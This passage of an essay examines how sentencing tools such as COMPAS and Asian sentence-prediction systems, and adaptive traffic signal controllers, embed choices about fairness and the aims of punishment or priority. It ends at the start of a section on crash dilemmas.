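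Rehabilitation, which aims to help Callum live without crime, might call for drug treatment and a job instead of prison. Another aim is condemnation, since the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a community uses punishment to express its disapproval of a crime. Callum's sentence should therefore be heavier than a shoplifter's and much lighter than an armed robber's. Equal treatment depends on what other offenders got. If a court in the next town gave a 19-year-old 12 months last week for a similar burglary, Callum has an argument for 12, even if both deserved 18.

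Legislatures often name several of these aims and leave judges to reconcile them. Canada's Criminal Code lists several purposes, to which the country's Supreme Court added retribution, while Israeli law makes proportionality "the guiding principle in sentencing", as Chiao (2018) notes in *Predicting Proportionality*. A sentencing tool can't leave this open, because any number it recommends will suit some aims better than others.

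### What a risk score leaves out

COMPAS is relevant to only one of these aims. It scores a defendant's risk from 1 to 10, using answers to 137 questions about him. In 2016, judges in nine American states received similar scores at sentencing. One was Wisconsin, whose Supreme Court requires a warning with them, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *State v. Loomis* (2017).

Even when the aim is prevention, a judge needs more than the score, which doesn't show how much a longer sentence would reduce Callum's chance of being arrested again. Suppose he has a 60 per cent chance of being arrested during his first two years at liberty, spread evenly over that time. Eight extra months in prison would take up a third of those two years. If five men like Callum each served the extra eight months, that would prevent about one arrest, or only postpone it, and add 40 months of imprisonment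 in total.

Whether that is worth it depends on how the court weighs the offenders' interests against those of possible victims. In *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, Bracanović (2025) examines whether risk tools are consistent with Peter Singer's preference utilitarianism, which gives equal interests equal weight whoever has them. A utilitarian of this kind could accept a longer sentence for a riskier offender, but would have to count the 40 months in full. Someone who believes punishment must be deserved would object that a forecast cannot make Callum deserve any of those months.

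The best-known study of COMPAS, *Machine Bias* by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica, examined its errors. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Police rearrested 61 per cent of the people COMPAS had classed as likely to reoffend, in some cases for offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Only 20 per cent of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

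COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 per cent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants. After adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, Angwin and colleagues found that black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind, and 77 per cent more likely to get one for violent crime.

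ProPublica's "Machine Bias" opened with two thefts of similar value. Brisha Borden, who was black and 18, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when a woman shouted. Vernon Prater, who was white and 41 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. One pair of cases can't show that a tool is biased, since any forecast will sometimes be wrong. The 23-year age difference may also explain part of the gap in scores, because COMPAS treats youth as a sign of risk.

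Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the findings in a technical reply published in July 2016. Its researchers argued that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness, and pointed out that a high score meant much the same thing for black and white defendants. In ProPublica's data, police rearrested about 63 per cent of the black defendants rated higher-risk and 59 per cent of the white ones.

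Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that a tool generally can't satisfy both measures when one group has a higher rate of rearrest than the other. In a given group, let

- *p* be the proportion of people whom police arrest again,
- *v* the proportion of those labelled high risk whom police arrest again,
- *t* the proportion of those arrested again whom the tool had labelled high risk, and
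- *f* the proportion of those not arrested again whom the tool had wrongly labelled high risk.

Out of *N* people, the tool correctly labels *Npt* as high risk. They make up a proportion *v* of everyone with that label, so the number wrongly labelled is *Npt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people whom police did not arrest again gives

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the tool never wrongly labels anyone high risk or never labels anyone high risk at all.

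For example, a tool might assess two groups of 1,000 people, with rearrest rates of 50 per cent and 30 per cent. In each group, it labels as high risk 60 per cent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 per cent of its high-risk labels are correct. In the first group, it labels 500 people high risk and is wrong about 200, or 40 per cent of the 500 who are not rearrested. In the second, it labels 300 people high risk and is wrong about 120, or 17 per cent of the 700 who are not rearrested. To match the first group's 40 per cent, it would have to mislabel another 160 people in the second group, and then only 39 per cent of its high-risk labels in that group would be correct.

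A judge has reason to want a risk score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has reason to want the same chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk as anyone else in that position. Unless prediction becomes nearly perfect, a score can't meet both demands, so somebody has to decide which matters more. The data also record arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be rearrested more often even if they commit no more crime, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for everyone will carry that difference into their sentences.

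### Tools that predict the judge

Several courts in Asia use software that recommends a sentence directly. Malaysia's tool first appeared in a magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu in February 2020, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026). The institute's *China* describes systems in Shanghai, Jiangsu and elsewhere. PDIS's *Answering "why only a light penalty?" for drink-driving* describes a system developed for Taiwan's judiciary from about 50,000 verdicts. The public can also use this system.

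| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's AI sentencing system | Age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity | A recommended range, based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak |
| Shanghai's 206 system | More than 50 variables, including employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the accused | Similar cases and a recommended sentence |
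| Little Judge Bao, China | The offence, its circumstances and any aggravating or mitigating factors | A predicted sentence and the steps leading to it |
| Jiangsu's warning platform | The case file and the actual sentence | A warning if the sentence is too far from the predicted one |
| Taiwan's drink-driving system | Factors such as breath alcohol and type of vehicle | A range of penalties and the verdicts in similar cases |

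These tools mostly draw on past sentences, so nobody can tell how much of a recommended sentence serves each aim of punishment. In a Malaysian case, the system recommended ten months for a man who possessed 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate gave him twelve, to send a "clear message" to other offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explanation. But the judges whose sentences produced the ten-month figure may also have wanted to deter others. If so, the magistrate counted deterrence twice and could not have known this from the recommendation.

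In a 2025 case the amount was 0.07 grams, seven times that in the earlier case, and the recommended sentence was again ten months. The magistrate followed the recommendation, and the High Court upheld the decision. The two offenders may have differed in ways that justified the same term, but no one can check this from the figure alone. The inputs also include marital status, and it is hard to see why a married man should deserve a different sentence for the same drugs.

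In Shanghai, both prosecutors and judges use the tool. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, report that 87 per cent of Chinese criminal cases now involve leniency in return for a guilty plea, and that prosecutors may show a defendant the predicted sentence while negotiating. Using data from the city's prosecution service, they found that cases handled with the system took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help and 65.6 per cent of those made without it. The higher acceptance rate is weak evidence that the sentences were fairer, because a system trained on judges' past decisions should be good at predicting which sentences judges will accept.

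Little Judge Bao comes closest to showing how it reaches a sentence. In one example it starts with a baseline of 66 to 69 months and adds a month because of the large sum of money involved. It then takes off 60 per cent for mitigating factors such as a guilty plea, a confession and compensation, which leaves 27 to 28 months. A defendant can see that those factors saved him more than three years, but not whether the reduction reflects his remorse, his better prospects of reform or the court time he saved. Each would justify a different reduction.

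*AI and Sentencing*, by Lu and Wang, describes a project for the Judicial Yuan, Taiwan's highest judicial body, in which people labelled the sentencing factors in 1,240 judgments on sexual offences and used the labels to train an AI system to find such factors by itself. Such a system could show a legislature which reasons judges give, but not whether those reasons determined the length of the sentence.

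### Putting the aims into the tool

An explicit design would divide the work as follows:

1. The legislature, or a sentencing council it has authorised, sets a range and a starting point for each offence.
2. It lists the features that raise or lower the sentence, with the weight of each and the aim it serves.
3. It states which aim takes priority when they conflict.
4. A probation officer enters the facts, and the prosecution and the defence can both correct them.
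5. The software recommends a term or a range, with the reasons for each adjustment.
6. The judge decides, and gives reasons for following or rejecting the recommendation.

Some of this exists without AI. English courts must follow the Sentencing Council's guidelines unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. An explicit tool would apply such guidelines and record how it got from the facts to the recommended sentence. Wu and Lin suggest two safeguards for the last three steps. Judges should form an initial opinion before they see the recommendation, and defence lawyers should have access to the same tools as prosecutors. Defence lawyers have no access to the Shanghai system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it.

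Bagaric and Wolf (2018), in *Sentencing by Computer*, propose something similar to the second step, a program with a fixed list of aggravating and mitigating factors and their weights. They argue that this could be more transparent than a judge's reasoning, and could remove discrimination if programmers check that no factor directly or indirectly disadvantages a group. They also hope that having to write the factors down would lead to wider sentencing reform.

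The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao prefers a tool that predicts what judges in the jurisdiction would consider a proportionate sentence. He objects mainly to Bagaric and Wolf's assumption that a sentence is the sum of its aggravating and mitigating features. Like Nair and Horty, he thinks a feature may count differently depending on which other features are present. A predictive model can learn these interactions from past cases without anyone stating them. Chiao also thinks this approach remains attractive even while people disagree about the purposes of punishment.

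That is an advantage, but it comes from leaving the disagreement unresolved. If judges in Callum's country have always added time for unemployment, the prediction will include the extra time, and he can't tell that it does. An explicit list can handle some combinations of factors through rules that weaken or reverse a factor, as in Graff's logic, but it will miss others. Chiao's model may be most useful as a check on the list. When the two give very different figures, judges have been either responding to something the list omits or doing something they shouldn't.

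Either tool needs a description of the crime. *Criminal Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2025) examines how hard it can be to give an adequate one, which Ryberg calls the input problem. Callum may have planned the burglary, or he may have noticed an open window. He may have chosen an empty house to avoid frightening anybody, or only to avoid getting caught. One probation officer might enter "some planning" and another "opportunistic", and if planning adds four months, the choice of word changes his sentence by four months. A language model could draft the description from the file, but the lawyers would still need to argue over that word before the software turned it into a number.

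### Eighteen, twenty-one or twenty-six months

Callum's age lowers his blame but raises his predicted risk. Risk tools weigh age heavily. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated in 2018 that age accounts for about 60 per cent of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. That year, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

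We can see how this affects a sentence by comparing Callum with a 35-year-old man who has the same record and committed an identical burglary. We assume that six of the eight months added for Callum's risk are due to his youth, so the older man's risk adds only two.

| Months | Callum, 19 | Older man, 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 24 |
| Reduction for youth | −6 | 0 |
| **Desert alone** | **18** | **24** |
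| Addition for risk | +8 | +2 |
| **Simple addition** | **26** | **26** |
| Range consistent with desert | 15 to 21 | 21 to 27 |
| **Prevention, capped by the desert range** | **21** | **26** |

With simple addition, both men get 26 months. The legislature said youth should reduce a sentence, but the risk score cancelled the reduction without anyone deciding it should. A judge who receives the score separately, on a sheet that doesn't mention age, may reduce Callum's sentence for his youth and then unknowingly reverse the reduction because of the score.

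The last row follows an approach called limiting retributivism, which the legal scholar Norval Morris developed. Desert is too imprecise to fix an exact term, so it sets the outer limits, and other aims can determine the sentence within them. If *D* is the deserved term, *r* the adjustment for risk, and *L* and *U* the lower and upper limits, the sentence is

*S* = min(*U*, max(*L*, *D* + *r*))

For Callum, *D* + *r* is 26 and *U* is 21, so he gets 21 months. He still serves three months more than the 18 he would get on desert alone, purely because of a forecast, but his youth now counts in his favour. The record would show the judge all three figures. If she doubts the forecast, or thinks prevention has no place in a first prison sentence, she can see that the sentence would then be 18 months.

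The result depends heavily on the width of the range. If the limits were one month either side of 18, he would get 19 months. With six months either side he would get 24, and with eight or more the cap would make no difference. Choosing the width means deciding how much extra punishment the state may impose for crimes people have not committed. The legislature, or a council acting on its instructions, should make that decision, rather than a committee treating it as a technical detail.

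The designers could also remove the effect of youth from the forecast by building the model with age included and then calculating everybody's risk as if they were 35. Deleting age from the model would not be enough, because other inputs, such as how recently Callum left school, carry much of the same information. With age set to 35, Callum's addition falls to two months, and he gets 20 months under simple addition or the cap. The forecast becomes less accurate, and someone who cares only about prevention will object that young men do reoffend more often. But they also tend to grow out of crime, so a two-year forecast is a poor guide to the danger he will pose at 30.

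### What the right sentence is

Whether a tool sentences better than a judge depends partly on what punishment is right. Thomsen (2020) argues in *Iudicium ex Machinae* that automated sentencing is permissible in principle, because a well-designed system would come closer to the just sentence than people do. He finds the common worries about transparency, privacy and bias either unpersuasive or inapplicable. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg is more doubtful, and argues in *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* that penal ethics largely lacks the resources to compare a tool's sentences with a judge's. Theorists who believe in desert agree that worse crimes deserve heavier punishments, but they have not established whether Callum's burglary deserves six months or 30. If a judge gives him 24 months and a tool gives him 18, they can't yet say which sentence is closer to what he deserves.

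Matching judges' current sentences does not avoid this problem. Many philosophers of punishment think courts imprison people for too long, and if they are right, a tool that matched current sentences perfectly would also be too harsh. Ryberg argues in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that reducing disparity may not help either, if offenders should get the sentences they deserve. Suppose Callum deserves 18 months, and one judge would give him 18 and another 24. If a tool persuades both to give him 21, the disparity is gone, but neither judge now gives him the sentence he deserves.

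Chiao proposes comparing a tool with existing practice instead of an ideal that no court has reached. Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, reply that nobody can call a change an improvement without some idea of its goal. They suggest asking whether a machine or a judge is better able to reach a legitimate decision.

Ryberg's doubts are a strong objection to any claim that a tool has found the right number of months, but they have less force against claims about how cases should rank against each other. People who disagree about the proper term for burglary can agree that Callum should get less than a man who did the same thing with a frightened family in the house, and that Callum's sentence should not depend on his postcode. A court can test both the tool and its own judges on hundreds of such pairs of cases. These tests won't show whether the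 whole scale is too severe, but a legislature can at least lower the scale if the tool makes it explicit.

### Condemnation, mercy and dignity

A judge who copies a burglar's sentence from a sentencing tool has not judged how wrong the burglary was, so it is hard to see how she could be condemning it. The condemnation might instead come from the people who wrote the rules. When a legislature sets a heavier penalty for burgling occupied homes, it condemns the crime without judging any individual burglar. A public sentencing council that chooses the tool's weights could do the same on the community's behalf.

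Nobody has authorised a private supplier to speak for the community. Its position is weaker still if its model learned the weights from data, because then no person decided that one crime was worse than another. Because a sentence expresses the community's condemnation, there is reason for public bodies to choose the weights themselves and publish them. But a court does more than express what the community thinks of burglary in general, which a published weight can do. The householder in the public gallery may also want someone to say what was wrong with this particular burglary.

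Rules can also convict people whose conduct is harmless. In China, Zhao Chunhua ran a stall where visitors shot at balloons with toy guns to win prizes. The guns met the legal definition of firearms, and a court sentenced her to three and a half years in prison. Software built on the same rules would probably have recommended something similar, since the rules made no allowance for how harmless her stall was. But a human court passed this sentence, so keeping a judge helps only if the judge is willing and able to depart from the rules.

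Mercy is different, because the rule may be good. Suppose Callum's mother has a few months to live. Her illness doesn't make the burglary less serious, and he still deserves 18 months, but a merciful judge might suspend the sentence so that he can be with her. If the legislature put dying parents on the list, every offender with a dying parent could demand the reduction, and it would be closer to a right than to mercy. Some people would welcome that, since judges may be quicker to pity a defendant who reminds them of their own children. The tool can leave room for mercy by recommending a term and letting the judge decide whether to impose all of it, and a court can record acts of mercy to see who receives them.

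Objections based on dignity are about how the state treats Callum, regardless of the length of his sentence. A court that imprisons him should treat him as a person who can understand reasons and answer them, which means listening when he explains himself and being open to changing its mind. An automated system could take his statement as input and produce a reply, but if Sison and Redín are right that a machine cannot take responsibility for a judgment, nobody would be answering him. This objection won't persuade people who care only about the length of the sentence. Some defendants may also prefer a consistent machine to a judge they suspect of prejudice, and respecting their dignity seems to require taking that preference seriously.

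### When the machine only advises

David Chelsom Vogt, a philosopher at Roskilde University's research centre on criminal justice and AI (CenCAI), distinguishes 13 ethical problems in his paper *AI in criminal sentencing*. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, he holds that six arise only if the machine decides: dealing with hard cases, expressing censure, transparency, justification, responsibility and dignity. The other seven remain when it advises a judge: how to assess the tool, its accuracy, its fairness, its perceived legitimacy, the influence of private companies, gradual changes to criminal justice, and how best to introduce the tool.

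This division suits a judge who reaches her own view before consulting the tool. Condemnation and dignity are then largely safe, because a person has heard Callum and decided what to say to him. Hard cases are safer too, provided she notices them. Chiao mentions what psychologists call "broken leg" cases, after a formula that predicts how often a man goes to the cinema but doesn't account for his broken leg.

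Transparency and justification do not belong on the first list if the advice has any effect. Suppose the judge would have given Callum 18 months but gives him 21 because of an unexplained recommendation. She owes him a reason for the extra three months and doesn't have one. An official's right to ignore the software also does little good if she rarely uses it, and responsibility can become unclear. In fieldwork in Shanghai, Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the recommendation first had great difficulty departing from it, and that the system gave everyone involved an excuse to blame somebody else for mistakes.

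For these reasons, some of the strongest supporters of AI in sentencing, including Mathis Schwarze and Julian Roberts in Ryberg and Roberts's collection *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*, want it to assist the judge rather than replace her. Their position is sound if the tool states its aims and gives reasons, because the judge can then disagree with a particular step. It is weaker if the tool gives only a prediction, since she has to accept or reject that as a whole.

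Gradual change is the hardest problem for a court to notice, because no single sentence looks wrong. Suppose judges come to think that burglaries that used to get 24 months should get 18. The tool still recommends 24, and each judge moves three-quarters of the way from her own view towards that figure, so they give 22.5 months. If the supplier retrains the tool on those sentences, they will next give about 21.4 months, and after another round about 20.5, still well above the 18 they think right. The council could change an explicit tool's starting point to 18 as soon as it agreed with the judges. To correct a predictive tool, the court would have to set aside some cases for judges to sentence without it, then retrain it on those alone.

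## Setting up traffic signal control

Traffic signal control is automated, and nobody reviews a signal's timing before the lights change. The city therefore has to settle in advance the questions that a judge can leave until the offender is in court, when the judge can still disregard a sentencing tool.

### From detector to green light

Adaptive signals adjust their timing to the traffic. Wire loops under the road detect vehicles, some cameras count people, and a push button registers that somebody wants to cross. Detectors well before the junction also let the controller forecast traffic a short time ahead. If twelve cars together pass a detector that is 20 seconds' drive from the stop line, the controller can predict a queue of twelve in 20 seconds unless the light is green. It then compares possible timings using an objective, the quantity it must minimize. Constraints, such as a minimum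 green time, rule some timings out. The controller applies the best remaining timing and starts again with new data, in some systems every few seconds.

SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Sydney, together control more than 60,000 junctions. Their makers keep the exact methods secret, so Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, pieced together a common version from the technical literature. It makes three adjustments. To share out the green time, it calculates each lane's degree of saturation, the proportion of the green that vehicles used:

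*DS* = (*g* − *W*)/*g*

Here *g* is the length of the green and *W* is the part of it that was wasted. If six seconds of a 30-second green are wasted, the lane scores 0.8. The approach with the highest score gets more green in the next cycle, up to a maximum. Every fifth cycle, the system also lengthens the cycle if the busiest lane scores above 0.925, or shortens it if that lane scores below 0.875. It staggers the greens at neighbouring junctions so that drivers on the most congested stretch meet one green light after another.

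This method gives side roads some protection, although nobody designed it to be fair. A main road with a long green light tends to waste part of it, so its score falls and the road stops gaining green time. Pedestrians get no such protection, because the score only measures vehicles.

### Cars, bus or pedestrians first

At a hypothetical junction, 20 cars carrying 24 people have just arrived on one road, and a bus carrying 40 people has just arrived on the other. Six pedestrians have waited 70 seconds to cross. Only one group can go now, and the other two must wait 30 more seconds.

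| Who goes first | Delay to vehicles (vehicle-seconds) | Delay to people (person-seconds) | Pedestrians' total wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 30 | 1,380 | 100 |
| Bus | 600 | 900 | 100 |
| Pedestrians | 630 | 1,920 | 70 |

Who goes first depends on what the signal is set to achieve, even when the detector data are the same. If the aim is to minimize delay to vehicles, the cars go first, because then only one vehicle, the bus, has to wait. If the aim is to minimize delay to people, the bus goes first. If nobody may wait longer than 90 seconds, the pedestrians go first.

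We can write all three policies in one form. Let group *i* contain *n*ᵢ people who have already waited *a*ᵢ seconds and will wait *d*ᵢ more, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of one person's second. The controller minimises

*J* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*n*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

and, if the city sets a limit *L*, it may only choose plans in which *a*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ ≤ *L* for every group.

Counting vehicles gives people very unequal weights. Each car counts as one and carries 1.2 people on average, so each occupant has a weight of 0.83. A bus carrying 40 people also counts as one, so each passenger has a weight of 0.025. Pedestrians have no weight. A second of a driver's time therefore counts 33 times as much as a second of a bus passenger's, and few councillors would vote for that weighting if someone stated it explicitly.

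With equal weights, the largest group goes first. The six pedestrians would go before the 40 bus passengers only if their time were weighted more than 6.7 times as heavily. Rain, exhaust fumes and the temptation to cross on red during long waits could justify giving pedestrians extra weight. But with a weight of seven, they would go first even if they had arrived one second ago.

A limit accounts for how long people have waited, but not how many are waiting. One pedestrian who had waited 70 seconds would stop the bus and all the cars, just as six would. In the example, the limit adds 1,020 person-seconds, or 17 minutes, to the total delay compared with letting the bus go. If the drivers had also waited 70 seconds, no plan could keep both groups under 90 seconds, so the controller would need another rule to choose between them.

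A compromise is to minimise the sum of the squares of people's total waits, so that each further second counts for more. Another 30 seconds adds 100² − 70² = 5,100 for each pedestrian, but only 30² = 900 for a passenger who has just arrived. The bus still goes first, because holding it would add 36,000 in total, while holding the pedestrians would add 30,600. The pedestrians would go first if they had waited more than 85 seconds. This method sensibly counts both the number of people and how long they have waited, but it is harder to explain than a limit.

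### Buses, ambulances and people who live nearby

Max-pressure control gives the green light to the traffic whose queue is longest compared with the queue on the road ahead. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes two ways a city can use it to favour buses. One version always serves a waiting bus, without counting passengers. The other weights vehicles by the number of people in them, so a long enough queue of cars can go before the bus.

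If our bus carried only three people, the fixed rule would still give it the green light, while the weighted version would give it to the 24 people in cars. These numbers leave out passengers waiting for the bus at later stops, so the fixed rule is less wasteful than it looks. Reliable buses may also persuade some of the drivers to leave their cars at home next year, but an objective covering only the next half-minute can't include that benefit. The weighted version also needs care about when to count a bus. *PriEco-DRL* (2026), a study of electric buses, uses a controller that ignores a bus while it is at a stop, where it can't use a green light.

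The added delay for drivers may be small. *Robust Integrated Priority and Speed Control based on Hierarchical Stochastic Optimization* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated a system that adjusts both signals and bus speeds. Buses kept to their timetable much better, and car delay rose by 0.8 to 5.2 per cent, with the larger increases in heavier traffic.

Ambulances and fire engines are a better case for a fixed rule than buses, since no number of slightly late commuters should outweigh one emergency vehicle. McPherson and Mladenović (2014) point out in *Ethical Principles for the Design of Next-Generation Traffic Control Technology* that conventional signals respond to urgency only for these vehicles. In *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?*, Mladenović, McPherson and Abbas give the example of two people approaching a junction, one going on holiday and the other going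 to hospital in an emergency. If both are in private cars, the signal treats them alike.

Designers usually enter safety margins as constraints, which makes them look like engineering facts. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second needs 10 seconds to cross a 12-metre road, but someone walking at 0.8 metres a second needs 15. A designer who allows 10 seconds has decided that the slower walker will still be in the road when the signal changes, unless a sensor extends the time. Transport for London (TfL) is installing more cameras that can tell wheelchair users from other people, and it expects the data to inform decisions about crossing times (TfL, 2026).

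Traffic signals also affect people who aren't travelling. If the controller keeps the main road clear by holding a queue outside a block of flats, the residents breathe the fumes, but the objective counts only the people in the queue. A city can add a term for emissions on particular streets. The British government blog post *Embracing machine learning to keep us all moving* (2019) describes a system in development that would let policy makers do this around schools and choose priorities among pedestrians, cyclists, buses, vans and cars.

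Poorer districts need separate attention, because equal weights at each junction can still produce unequal waits over a whole journey. A woman without a car who crosses six main roads on her way to work could wait nine minutes without any signal exceeding the 90-second limit. To find out whether this happens mostly in poorer districts, the city has to add up delays by route and neighbourhood.

### Fairness in simulated traffic

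Most research on traffic signals that learn still judges them by counting vehicles. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies of reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*. Only two of the studies included pedestrians in the reward. Their own controller loses one point per second for each person waiting at a crossing or sitting in a vehicle that has slowed below 5 km/h. They trained it on a simulation of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne and ran each test 20 times.

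In rush-hour traffic, it caused 37 per cent less delay to people than fixed timings did, and the average pedestrian's wait fell from 304 seconds to 72. The fixed timings took no account of pedestrians, so they were easy to beat. A comparison with another learning system, when the roads were almost full, shows the moral choice better:

| | Average delay per vehicle | Average wait per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
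| Rival learning system | 218 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues' controller | 192 seconds | 63 seconds |

Their controller reduced the total delay to people by less than 3 per cent, while pedestrians' waits increased by half. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in lighter traffic, and think this is probably because far more people were in vehicles than on foot. They describe treating every traveller equally as equity, but that policy can put a small group at a disadvantage at every junction. A council that wants to protect pedestrians would have to give them more weight or limit how long they wait.

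Riehl and colleagues tested two changes to their version of SCOOT and SCATS. One reduces the busiest approach's priority for extra green time as waiting times build up on the other approaches, using a penalty that grows exponentially. The other ends the current green early when a vehicle arrives at a red light and faces a long wait, then gives the time back to the interrupted traffic in the next cycle. They simulated five junctions in the German town of Esslingen on a weekday afternoon, with 20 runs for each controller.

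They measured fairness in four ways: how equally vehicles shared the delay, the longest delay, the total travel time and the average delay. Equality can mislead as a target, because a controller that delayed every vehicle by five minutes would score perfectly. The original system had an average delay of 127 seconds and a longest delay of 878. Taking waiting times into account reduced these to 114 and 852 seconds. Ending green lights early reduced the longest delay to 808 seconds but left the average about the same. The longest delay varied so much between runs that neither reduction in it is strong evidence of improvement. Both versions did far better than fixed timings, under which the longest delay was about 45 minutes.

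The results for side roads are less clear. In one set of figures, the version that accounts for waiting times reduced the median delay on both main and side roads, but reduced it more on main roads, so the gap between them grew from 22 seconds to 31. In another set, average delays rose on both, and the gap shrank from six seconds to less than two. Drivers on side roads could not tell from these figures whether the new system would treat them more fairly. None of the measures cover pedestrians.

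Better signal control can sometimes help one group with little harm to another. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learning system that controlled crossings between junctions cut pedestrians' average wait from 5.9 seconds to 2.1, mainly by switching the lights more often to match demand. Pedestrians waited no longer than at crossings without signals, where conflicts with vehicles rose steeply as traffic grew. A city should look for gains like these first, because it has to choose between groups only when no such gains remain.

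### London's green-by-default crossings

London has tried such a change on real streets. At an ordinary crossing, the signal stays green for vehicles until a pedestrian presses the button. In 2021, Transport for London (TfL) reversed this at 18 crossings, so that the signal stayed green for pedestrians until a detector sensed an approaching vehicle. TfL's trial report, *Green Person Authority* (2021), compares the crossings before and after the change.

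Pedestrians gained an average of 56 minutes of green time in each 12-hour day, and more of them obeyed the signals. Journey times rose by at most 9 seconds for buses and 11 for general traffic, which is small enough to be normal variation. Pedestrians at a crossing saved a combined average of 1.3 hours a day. Split among a thousand people, that would be under five seconds each, so the change in priority may matter more to them than the time. Crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles in 12 hours gained one to two hours of pedestrian green, while busier ones gained 10 to 35 minutes.

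Some crossings in the trial also had a setting that ended a long green for vehicles after a fixed maximum time. More drivers ran red lights at those crossings, perhaps because they thought the signals were faulty, and TfL switched the setting off everywhere. Drivers might find a limit more reasonable if it applied only when somebody was waiting to cross, but a city would have to test that too. When Highways published *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings*, 21 such crossings were operating, out of about 6,400 signals in London.

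TfL's larger project is to replace SCOOT. According to TfL's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, SCOOT cuts delay by 13 per cent and helps late buses, but was "struggling to optimise effectively for everyone". ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, describes SCOOT's successor, FUSION, as "policy-driven" and says it considers all road users. TfL's *London on the move* (2026) set a target of 500 FUSION sites by the end of 2025/26 and 4,350 by the end of 2030/31.

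The plan also publishes priorities for each part of the city. Walking, cycling and buses come first in central London, for example, while outer London must also keep reliable routes for freight. This is more open than an unexplained objective, but the plan doesn't specify how much a second of a pedestrian's time counts relative to a driver's, so nobody could use it to work out who would go first at our invented junction.

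### Published weights or reasoning in operation

In ordinary traffic, publicly set weights and limits are enough. The controller can apply them in a fixed order:

1. Keep every safety margin.
2. Let emergency vehicles through.
3. Keep everyone's wait under the limit.
4. Minimise the weighted delay to people.

If the controller follows fixed rules and a bus driver complains about waiting for pedestrians, an engineer can rerun that signal cycle from the recorded data and show why the pedestrians went first. A controller that made a new moral judgment for each green light would be harder to check, and might treat identical queues differently on different days. A person would also have too little time to decide each case.

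Publishing the weights is less informative when the controller has learned its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone a weight of one, but nobody could have predicted from this that pedestrians would wait 63 seconds. The weight also affects the controller only during training, so a council that changed it would have to retrain and retest the system. A city that uses a learning system should therefore publish the resulting waits as well as the weights, and put the limits in separate code that the learned part can't override.

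The first argument for reasoning during operation is that a system that could tell a holidaymaker from a person rushing to hospital would do better than fixed weights. Mladenović and colleagues propose that people in self-driving vehicles choose a priority for each trip. *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?*, published by Atlas of Science, explains that everyone would start with the same number of credits, which have no monetary value, and would gain or lose them according to the priority they chose. This avoids selling priority to the highest bidder, and the controller doesn't need to judge urgency because the traveller does. But a parent who has used up her credits may still have a sick child in the car, and the proposal gives pedestrians no way to claim priority.

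Unforeseen emergencies make a stronger case for using an AI model. Suppose a storm floods an underpass just beyond a junction, and cars begin to stall in the water. The detectors on the far side register an empty road, which a max-pressure controller could treat as spare capacity, sending more cars into the water. Its weights on delay may be fair, but they don't account for the danger to drivers. A police officer would see that danger at once. An AI model that can interpret camera images might see it too, and could hold the traffic before anyone in the control room noticed.

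The difficulty is that such emergencies are rare. In the city with 500 junctions and 480,000 cycles a day, one cycle in 100,000 might involve a real emergency, or about five a day. A model that recognised all of them but also raised a false alarm in one ordinary cycle in 1,000 would produce about 480 false alarms a day. If it could change the signals without restriction, it would make about 100 wrong changes for every right one.

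A human operator could use the same alarms. They would reach the control room about once every three minutes, and an operator can look at a camera image in a few seconds. London already has staff watching the network at all hours. If nobody responded within 20 seconds, the system could switch for two minutes to an emergency plan that the council had approved in advance, such as stopping all traffic towards the underpass. The safety margins would still apply. Even if the staff missed every false alarm, each junction would run an emergency plan for only about two minutes a day on average.

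This gives the city most of the benefit of reasoning in operation, because the model only has to detect that something is badly wrong, not decide whose time matters more. The arrangement still needs trials, since a storm could set off alarms at fifty junctions at once, when the operators are busiest. Riehl and colleagues also list incidents and sensor failures among the conditions in which nobody has yet tested their fairer controllers.

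### Crash dilemmas and everyday risk

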